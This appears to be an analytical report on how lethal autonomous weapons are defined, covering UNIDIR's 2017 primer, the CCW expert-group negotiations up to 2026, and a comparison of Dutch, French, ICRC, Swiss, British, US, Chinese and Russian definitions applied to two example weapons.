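UNIDIR's main objection is that automation changes the people who work with it, often for the worse. UNIDIR cites a study of the Patriot air defence system, whose crews shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen. A person was supervising the system, but people in that role can come to trust whatever the screen shows.

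A system that includes a human is also difficult to test. A radar's error rate is much the same from one day to the next, but an operator's depends on sleep, training, workload and fear. Operators in a trial know that evaluators are watching, and they have probably not just sat through a long series of false alarms. An inspector can confirm that the weapon has an approval button, but not how long the operator thinks before pressing it.

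### Describing the task

The task-based approach defines an autonomous weapon by the tasks a person has delegated to it. The ICRC, its main proponent, identifies two critical functions, selecting targets and attacking them. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets. Attacking includes any use of force to neutralise, damage or destroy them. Under this approach, a weapon that does both without human intervention is autonomous, whether it runs on a neural network or on rules from the 1970s.

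Such a definition does not become outdated as the technology changes, and UNIDIR thought it simple enough for broad agreement. It also covers the supply convoy, because the vehicle's other uses do not matter. It does not imply that the weapons it covers are bad or need regulating.

The main objection to this approach is that it is too broad. It covers existing weapons such as Phalanx. It may also cover radars, drones and databases that are not attached to any gun, because modern armies use them to help select targets. If detecting and tracking are part of selecting, much surveillance equipment performs part of a critical function.

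The complaint about Phalanx is persuasive only if calling a weapon autonomous is a step towards restricting it. To ease the fear that the label would lead to restrictions, UNIDIR proposed that governments do their work in a different order.

### Two proposals for the order of work

UNIDIR regarded the three approaches as complementary and proposed taking them in turn. Governments would first agree on the role they want humans to keep, for operational, legal and ethical reasons. They would then identify the tasks in which autonomy might call that role into question. Finally, they would turn to technology, describe the features that future weapons should have or avoid, and decide how to regulate those weapons.

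If, for example, governments agree that a person must decide whether to attack another person, they can focus on the selection of human targets and set aside navigation and missile interception. The technical discussion then narrows to questions such as whether a sensor can trigger on a human shape and whether soldiers in the field could change that setting.

Under UNIDIR's other proposal, governments would first write a broad definition that covered all possible autonomous systems, then identify the potentially problematic uses within it, and finally choose a policy for those uses alone. Phalanx would meet the definition from the start, but its use might never be identified as potentially problematic.

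UNIDIR does not discuss how the two proposals fit together, and they conflict over when to agree on the role that people must keep. That agreement is already a policy decision, probably the most important one. Starting with people puts it at the beginning, while starting with the category leaves it until late. Delegates could combine the two by using tasks to define the category and human control to identify the problems, although that changes the order UNIDIR gave for the approaches.

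The case for defining autonomous weapons first and regulating them later is that governments have less reason to skew a definition that has no consequences. If everything in the definition is due for restriction, a government that owns a ship-defence gun will try to word the definition to exclude it.

But if the government expects rules to follow, a narrow definition is an easy precaution, because a later instrument might restrict a weapon inside the category and probably won't cover one outside it. UNIDIR noticed that some states were reluctant to define the weapons broadly for this reason, and replied that they should not confuse definition with regulation. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that a broad definition won't lead to broad restrictions later.

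The CCW's consensus rule offers partial protection, because any party can still block the policy at the end. It offers none outside the CCW, and states that want a treaty could take an agreed definition to the General Assembly, or to separate negotiations as they did with cluster munitions. Separating the definition from the policy should therefore work better on governments that trust the CCW than on those that think the discussion will eventually leave it.

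### The argument in November 2017

Some delegations rejected the separation from the start. Acheson reports that Argentina and Mexico asked for a definition that could lead towards a prohibition. France and Italy said the subject was only future technology, while Egypt thought it could include existing systems. Sweden considered a technical definition problematic because the technology is dual-use, and Finland suggested agreeing on critical functions. Israel thought it was too early to define the weapons. Britain thought a ban would be premature without a definition.

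Acheson calls this a catch-22 because, under consensus, Israel's position blocks the step that Britain's position depends on. Egypt suggested that governments did not need to define autonomous weapons first, since they had begun work on banning blinding lasers without an agreed definition.

In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper submitted three days before the session, the United States proposed that the GGE identify general characteristics of LAWS instead of adopting a definition. These would help delegates understand what people usually mean by LAWS without establishing what the term includes and excludes. The United States argued that the group could discuss the issues without drawing that boundary because existing law already applies to every weapon.

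The primer's most interesting argument is that lawyers write definitions to serve particular rules. The CCW defines a "remotely-delivered mine" because a protocol restricts such mines. A group that has not chosen any rules cannot know which details matter. This is a serious objection to starting with the category, and the exemption in the cluster munitions ban supports it, since the exemption's weight limit makes sense only as part of the ban.

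The paper also warns against technical thresholds. In the American view, the type of algorithm is as irrelevant to the law of war as whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel, and what matters is how people use the weapon and what they expect it to do. UNIDIR made a similar criticism of the technology-centred approach. The two also agreed that any common understanding should not prejudge policy, but UNIDIR concluded that the definition should be broad with no policy attached, while the United States concluded that there should be no definition.

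The American position is convincing about technology but less convincing about which weapons to include. Without a stated scope, every government can join the discussion while insisting that its own weapons are not the subject. Describing characteristics is enough for an academic discussion, but delegates who want to write an obligation need to specify what it applies to.

### Four more approaches in 2018

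The Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the GGE in 2017 and 2018. His summary of the 2018 talks describes four approaches to "characterization", the looser term the group adopted. Only two of them resemble UNIDIR's three. The accountability approach focuses on which functions and decisions people hand to machines, in the context of a weapon's use, and so combines tasks with human responsibility. The purpose-oriented approach begins with the consequences that governments want or want to avoid, which is close to UNIDIR's point that definitions depend on concerns.

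The separative and cumulative approaches are ways of managing a list of characteristics. Delegates using the separative approach discard characteristics that have no bearing on the CCW's purposes and keep those that clearly do. With the cumulative approach, they put every characteristic on a master list, then test each against technical, humanitarian or security criteria. Delegates could use either approach to organise a meeting, but would still have to decide which weapons count as autonomous.

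The whole CCW Group of Governmental Experts adopted more useful conclusions. It said that purely technical characteristics "may alone not be sufficient", partly because technology changes quickly. It also said that a general threshold of autonomy would be difficult to set, since the functions of one weapon can differ in autonomy. The group considered a focus on the human element necessary and held that a characterization should not prejudge policy choices. Some delegations disagreed with the last point and said policy should drive definitions, "not the other way around".

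Much of this matches the primer, but that is weak evidence of influence. Sweden and the United States argued against technical definitions in the same month that UNIDIR published the primer, and the ICRC had promoted a focus on critical functions since 2014.

### The text of 2025 and 2026

In 2023 the CCW's parties told the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so they too put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch organised the work around the rolling text. He lists its five parts in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (2025) as a working characterization, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility and accountability.

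This resembles UNIDIR's plan to start with the category only on paper, because delegates negotiated all the parts at once. The December 2025 draft states that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government could trade wording in the characterization for wording in the prohibitions. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists two revisions of the characterization on successive days in September 2025 and the chair's thoughts on critical functions on the third day.

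The December draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts defines a LAWS mainly by its tasks, as a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. The draft doesn't specify a level of intelligence, require learning or list hardware. It also allows for later changes, including the possible exclusion of certain types of system, which let governments accept a broad category for the time being.

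A later part of the draft makes human control a condition for lawful use. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself. These limits partly answer the objection about testing, because an investigator can check whether an officer limited a weapon to two hours, five square kilometres and three attacks, but may never learn how hard the officer thought.

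By then, the wording no longer included "meaningful". UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the GGE's final session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

At that session, which began on 31 August 2026, governments bargained over scope much as UNIDIR had feared. They mainly disputed a sentence excluding weapons sent against a target, or a specific group of targets, that people had already chosen. The exclusion was meant for systems such as fire-and-forget missiles. Ireland called it a loophole, according to a United Nations transcript, because an operator's assessment goes out of date as the weapon travels further and operates for longer. For example, an officer might choose a column of trucks at noon, and refugees could be riding in it by evening. Bangladesh wanted "a group of specific targets" in place of "a specific group of targets", so that a person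 would have to choose each target, not just the group. Ireland also said it was futile to seek watertight wording before negotiations had begun.

South Korea wanted to add lethal force to the opening sentence, and Panama replied that IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death. The final version describes weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by the system's operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the group had considered and rejected wording based on a system's design purpose or primary function. The characterization would therefore cover UNIDIR's armed supply convoy if its gun could kill and choose its own targets.

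"Operating together" replaced "functionally integrated", and in den Bosch said the meaning was the same. Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two may well operate together. In a network where the sensors that find, confirm and track a target change from day to day, nobody could say in advance which of them belong to the weapon. Sari suggests that equipment that is not a weapon might then need an Article 36 review. UNIDIR had raised the same difficulty about task-based definitions in 2017.

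### Whether the separation worked

Türkiye's position is the best evidence that it did. In 2017 it had suggested meaningful human control as a baseline for understanding autonomous weapons. In 2026 it opposed any step towards a binding instrument but was ready to join consensus on the report, on the understanding that the characterization was descriptive and created no obligations. It would presumably have resisted the same paragraph in a draft treaty.

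Other governments had good reason to doubt that the text would stay descriptive. By 4 September, 76 states had backed negotiations on the basis of the group's text, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A delegation that expected the characterization to reappear as the first article of a treaty would have needed to take its wording seriously, which probably explains much of the effort that delegates put into a paragraph with no legal force.

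Campaigners also had strategic reasons to support a broad category. Stop Killer Robots wanted to keep the characterization wide and leave the definition for treaty negotiations. The ICRC also opposed any narrowing, and proposed its ban on weapons that target people as a separate provision. UNIDIR had recommended the same structure, a wide category with a rule for the problematic part of it. But governments did not adopt the ICRC's rule, and the prohibitions in the December draft mostly restate IHL. The GGE described the category but agreed on very little about which weapons in it should face new restrictions.

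According to a United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, the GGE's report to the CCW's Review Conference of November 2026 recommended that the parties endorse the set of elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group's work would continue. Austria warned at that meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing, and wanted the elements to be the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, while China asked for a mandate that all sides could accept. The recommendations did not settle whether any instrument would be legally binding, so a government that feared a treaty had the same reason as in 2017 to keep the category narrow.

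## Six proposed definitions put to the test

The last part of the primer examines six definitions then in circulation, from the Netherlands, France, the ICRC, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The definitions date from 2012 to 2017, and most of the six have since changed or supplemented theirs. None of the five governments blocked the characterization that the GGE adopted in September 2026. But that text describes the subject of the talks and is not binding, so a defence ministry can keep a different definition for its own weapons.

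### Weapons that nobody can stop

The Dutch definition covers a weapon that finds and attacks targets matching criteria people set beforehand. A person must also have deployed it "on the understanding that an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped". UNIDIR counts this as a human-centred definition because the Dutch paper sets out what people must do at every stage, from designing and testing the weapon to assessing the damage afterwards. UNIDIR thinks the paper is right to consider all these stages.

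The Dutch definition's condition about stopping is a problem, because a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself does not count as autonomous if someone can call it off. UNIDIR thought the definition might therefore cover only a few systems, such as swarms and submersibles without communications. The Dutch saw no reason why a state would want a weapon that was intrinsically outside human control. Yet they held that people's choices before launch, in the "wider loop", gave enough control even over a weapon that could not be stopped. UNIDIR replied that a large degree of control is lost once nobody can stop the attack. It added that people might not keep the earlier tasks either, since the F-35 fighter could already do some of its own damage assessment.

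France's 2016 definition is mostly technology-centred. It describes a future machine that moves, adapts to its surroundings and fires a lethal munition with "a total absence of human supervision" and no link of any kind to the chain of command. UNIDIR credits it with being specific and clearly distinguishing automatic from autonomous weapons.

The supervision condition excludes many systems, such as an underwater drone that operates alone for a month but reports to its commander once a week. It also fails to separate future weapons from existing ones, although France maintained that LAWS did not yet exist. Fire-and-forget munitions need no guidance after launch, and some cruise missiles already recognise their targets without supervision.

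France's definition depends heavily on learning. France argued that nobody could program a machine for every battlefield situation, so a LAWS would probably have to teach itself and would choose targets independently of its programmed criteria. UNIDIR objected that developers can freeze a system's learning before deployment. A trained system may also assign an unfamiliar object to a category from its training, which is a mistake rather than a new choice of target. France expected the LAWS it described to be unpredictable yet select targets in full compliance with IHL, but it is hard to see how a legal reviewer could establish that an unpredictable system would comply.

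Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, make the more basic objection that France confuses autonomy with a lack of control. A machine can work without help while a person still supervises it and can switch it off.

In 2022 the Netherlands and France joined five other European governments in proposing to outlaw LAWS that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomy. The proposal used something close to the French definition to describe what to ban, within a wider category that both governments had previously left out.

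### What it means to select

The ICRC's task-based definition covers any weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. UNIDIR liked its neutrality and thought the definition supported Article 36 reviews and testing throughout a weapon's life.

The definition's weak point is the word "select", which the ICRC explained as "search for or detect, identify, track, select". This explanation is circular and combines different acts, because detecting a target means sensing that it is there, while selecting it means choosing it from the possible targets. Suppose engineers store the signature of a certain type of radar in a missile, which later finds such a radar and dives on it. One could say that people selected the target when they stored the signature and that the missile only matched it, but then hardly any weapon selects targets. One could also say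 that the missile selected that particular radar at the moment of attack, which would mean that many existing weapons select targets.

The ICRC's 2021 position supports the second reading. It describes a weapon that strikes when its sensors detect something matching a general target profile, so the user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will happen. UNIDIR had suggested a different change, dropping the word "autonomous", because the definition also covers automatic weapons.

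Switzerland's definition is broader still, covering weapons that can perform "tasks governed by IHL in partial or full replacement of a human". The Swiss called their approach compliance-based, but it is also task-based, since it divides an attack into tasks and identifies which of them a machine has taken over. UNIDIR valued its flexibility, because governments would not need to settle whether autonomy is a matter of degree or whether a weapon must be lethal. If a weapon included software that judged proportionality for the operator, reviewers would have to examine that software even though a person still decided to fire.

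But partial replacement is common in modern armed forces. UNIDIR gives the example of an unguided bomb. If planners used a program to work out which bomb to drop, and a "weapon system" includes all the related equipment and services, then a machine has partly replaced a human and the bomb belongs to an AWS. Nearly every current weapon would then qualify. The Swiss definition is useful as a checklist for lawyers, who need to know about the planning program, but it would be a poor basis for a special rule on autonomous weapons. The GGE's 2026 text is much narrower because it covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target, not those that only help with one of those tasks.

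### A machine that understands its orders

British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". This definition is technology-centred because it depends on the machine's abilities. UNIDIR writes that the British, like the ICRC, focus on cognitive capabilities more than on critical functions. This must be a slip for "unlike the ICRC", since UNIDIR explains both before and after this passage that critical functions are the core of the ICRC's definition.

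UNIDIR credits the British with anticipating soldiers and machines that share an understanding of a mission, and with recognising that autonomy involves choosing between courses of action. It also approves of counting a machine as autonomous even when a person is monitoring it. It objects that their definition sets a very high threshold and that nobody knows how to test whether a machine meets it.

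A high threshold excludes crude weapons, even one that attacks the wrong people because it lacks any understanding. Britain acknowledged that defensive guns such as Phalanx acquire and engage targets without human involvement, but it treated them as an exception to its position that people always make such decisions. It also said it had no plans to acquire fully autonomous weapons. The non-profit Article 36 pointed out, in a passage that Taddeo and Blanchard quote, that such statements could appear progressive without constraining British weapons at all.

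UNIDIR doubted that machines could meet it either. It considered learning the meaning of language, gestures and social conventions well enough to recognise intent an unsolved problem, and expected it to remain so for some time. Most of this doubt is now out of date, because AI agents in 2026 accept a goal in ordinary language, infer much of what the user left out, plan the steps and work for hours without help. Taddeo and Blanchard, who thought as late as 2022 that AI was very unlikely to gain the abilities in the British definition, now look wrong as well, at least about what such systems can do. Weapons are further behind. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that no armed force has fielded a drone that can take a goal and do everything else itself, though Russia has come closest.

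Testing remains a problem because a system can do what a commander wants without understanding it. An earlier British text, from 2016, required a machine to understand what a commander intends and "perhaps more importantly why". For example, a commander might order armed drones to keep a bridge open so that civilians can leave a town. Once all the civilians had crossed, a system that understood this purpose would ask whether to stop, while one that had only learned to defend bridges would keep shooting. The two would behave identically in any trial that ended before then, so testers would find the difference only if they thought to test what happens afterwards.

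One could count a system as understanding if it passes a set number of such trials. That would make the definition usable, but someone would have to choose the trials and the pass mark, and a government could choose them so that its own weapons failed.

Britain has moved away from this approach. In a 2018 concept note, the Ministry of Defence conceded that there was no clear and agreed boundary between automation and autonomy. In its 2022 policy, it instead called for context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition, but the government declined.

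### When the choice is made

The Pentagon wrote the American definition for its own use, in Directive 3000.09 of 2012. It defines an AWS as a weapon that needs no "further intervention" from its operator to choose and attack targets after someone has activated it. This resembles the ICRC's definition, but UNIDIR sees the Pentagon's as based on where the decision is made rather than on a list of functions. A missile can search for targets, track them, rank them and time its own shot and still be only "semi-autonomous", provided an operator chose the individual target or "specific target group". UNIDIR considered this the most detailed public policy on autonomous weapons in the world, and noted that the definition would not need to change with the technology.

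The definition needs to make clear when selection happens. UNIDIR imagined a commander sending a weapon to search an area for any target in its library, which holds M1 tanks, Apache helicopters and Patriot missile batteries. If deciding to destroy those types of target counts as selecting them, the weapon is semi-autonomous, but so is almost every other weapon, because commanders usually know what they want to hit. Commanders could also be tempted to name ever larger groups, such as "vehicles" or "all military aged men", and the paperwork would still record a human decision.

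The United States reissued the directive in January 2023, and its glossary clarified that a specific target group must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. The weapon in UNIDIR's example is therefore autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new directive did not radically change the old policy. That is fair overall, but this glossary entry closes a large loophole.

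A smaller problem is that whether a missile counts as semi-autonomous can depend on where it is used. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only the targets they chose. A fire-and-forget missile qualifies if tactics make it as likely as possible that its seeker will detect only those targets when it switches on. Users can reasonably expect this with a lone warship in the open ocean, but much less so in a crowded strait.

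Under the 2023 directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles by attacking objects, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. UNIDIR recommended this structure to diplomats. The Pentagon could comfortably accept a broad definition because it also wrote the exemptions. In Geneva, where others would have a say in the rules, the United States offered the same definition only as an illustration.

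According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered another update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security, an online forum on law and security, complained that people routinely confused terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

CSIS wants the new version of the directive to cover software that assigns targets to drones, if the software can select and engage targets without an operator. The existing definition does not mention hardware, so it could already be read to include such software. But the directive exempts unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, so an official could argue that it does not apply to a targeting program on a server. Switzerland's definition would have covered the program even if a person approved each strike.

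### Two weapons, six answers

The table compares the definitions by applying their published wordings to two weapons. One is a C-RAM battery guarding a base, with a soldier who can stop it firing. The other is a loitering munition that a commander sends to an area to attack any radar matching a stored signature, considered both with and without a recall link. The assessments were made independently for this report, and none is official.

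| Definition | Supervised C-RAM battery | Radar-hunting munition with recall link | Same munition without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (2017) | Not autonomous: a person can stop it | Not autonomous: a person can recall it | Autonomous |
| France (2016) | Not autonomous: a person supervises it | Not autonomous: it has a link to the chain of command | Probably not autonomous: it follows preset criteria |
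| ICRC (2016) | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Switzerland (2017) | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| United Kingdom (2017) | Not autonomous: it understands no intent | Not autonomous, for the same reason | Not autonomous, for the same reason |
| United States (2023) | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Autonomous, with senior review | Autonomous, with senior review |

Three of the six definitions, those of the ICRC, Switzerland and the United States, include C-RAM because the machine rather than the soldier picks which incoming shell to shoot at. The United States nevertheless exempts it from senior review because it attacks objects, protects people and has a supervisor. The other three definitions exclude C-RAM for unrelated reasons. If the soldier could no longer stop it, the Dutch definition would include it, but the British one would still exclude it because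 C-RAM would not understand its orders any better.

Removing the munition's recall link changes its classification only under the Dutch definition. An engineer could therefore take a weapon out of the Dutch category by fitting a radio, even if nobody was watching what it attacked. If the enemy jammed that radio, as may well happen near an air defence radar, the munition would still not be autonomous under the Dutch wording, because its commander launched it on the understanding that someone could recall it.

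France's definition is the hardest to apply. Without the link, the munition meets the condition about supervision, but it only matches a signature that people stored, which France would probably consider automatic. France also said that LAWS did not exist, whereas munitions like this one have existed for decades. UNIDIR adds that "lethal" implies human targets, and this munition targets radars. The result is still uncertain because France wrote only that a LAWS would "most likely" learn.

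Under the ICRC and Swiss definitions, the link does not affect whether the weapon is autonomous, though it may affect whether an attack is lawful. Under the American definition, the link might make the munition operator-supervised. The munition would still need senior review, because the exemption is for defence and this munition searches for radars to attack.

### Definitions from outside the West

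All five governments in the primer's sample are Western. UNIDIR presented the six definitions as illustrations, not a survey, but it left out two of the largest military powers in the talks.

China's 2018 paper for the GGE, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, lists five basic characteristics of LAWS. The weapon must be lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout the task, be impossible to terminate once started, kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. This list combines the Dutch condition about stopping with the French interest in learning, and adds indiscriminate killing. Neither C-RAM nor the radar-hunting munition comes close to meeting all five. IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on this category would add very little to existing law.

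The Chinese military had used a much wider definition in 2011, covering a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. In 2022 China kept the five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and recognised a second, acceptable kind that stays under human control.

Russia's papers for the GGE describe a LAWS as an unmanned device, other than ordnance, that carries out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. Excluding ordnance rules out loitering munitions, and requiring no operator involvement rules out C-RAM as long as a soldier supervises it. Russia also argued, in a passage quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, that understanding of these weapons was too approximate to justify preventive restrictions. Russia and China would exclude C-RAM, as would Britain, France and the Netherlands, so narrow definitions come from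 more than one side.

Taddeo and Blanchard examined twelve official definitions from 2012 to 2020. They added those of Canada, China, Germany, Israel, Norway and NATO to the primer's six, so their sample has much the same gap. Only the French and Chinese definitions mention learning. Taddeo and Blanchard consider its omission from the others serious, because learning makes a weapon harder to predict. Israel hardly defines anything in its text, but insists that people always decide and that nobody should speak of a weapon "deciding".

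They then offer their own definition, which they call value-neutral. It defines an AWS as an artificial agent that can change its internal states to pursue a goal without another agent's direct intervention. An AWS is deployed to exert physical force and can "identify, select or attack" a target by itself. It may be able to learn, but need not be, and it can operate with or without human control. The definition excludes landmines because they only react to a trigger.

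Separating autonomy from control improves on the French and Dutch definitions, since fitting a radio no longer changes how the weapon is classified. But the "or" is a problem because a tank whose software identifies enemy vehicles but leaves every shot to the gunner might qualify as autonomous. The Swiss definition has the same difficulty. The definition also wouldn't be neutral in its effects, since it would probably make C-RAM an autonomous weapon.
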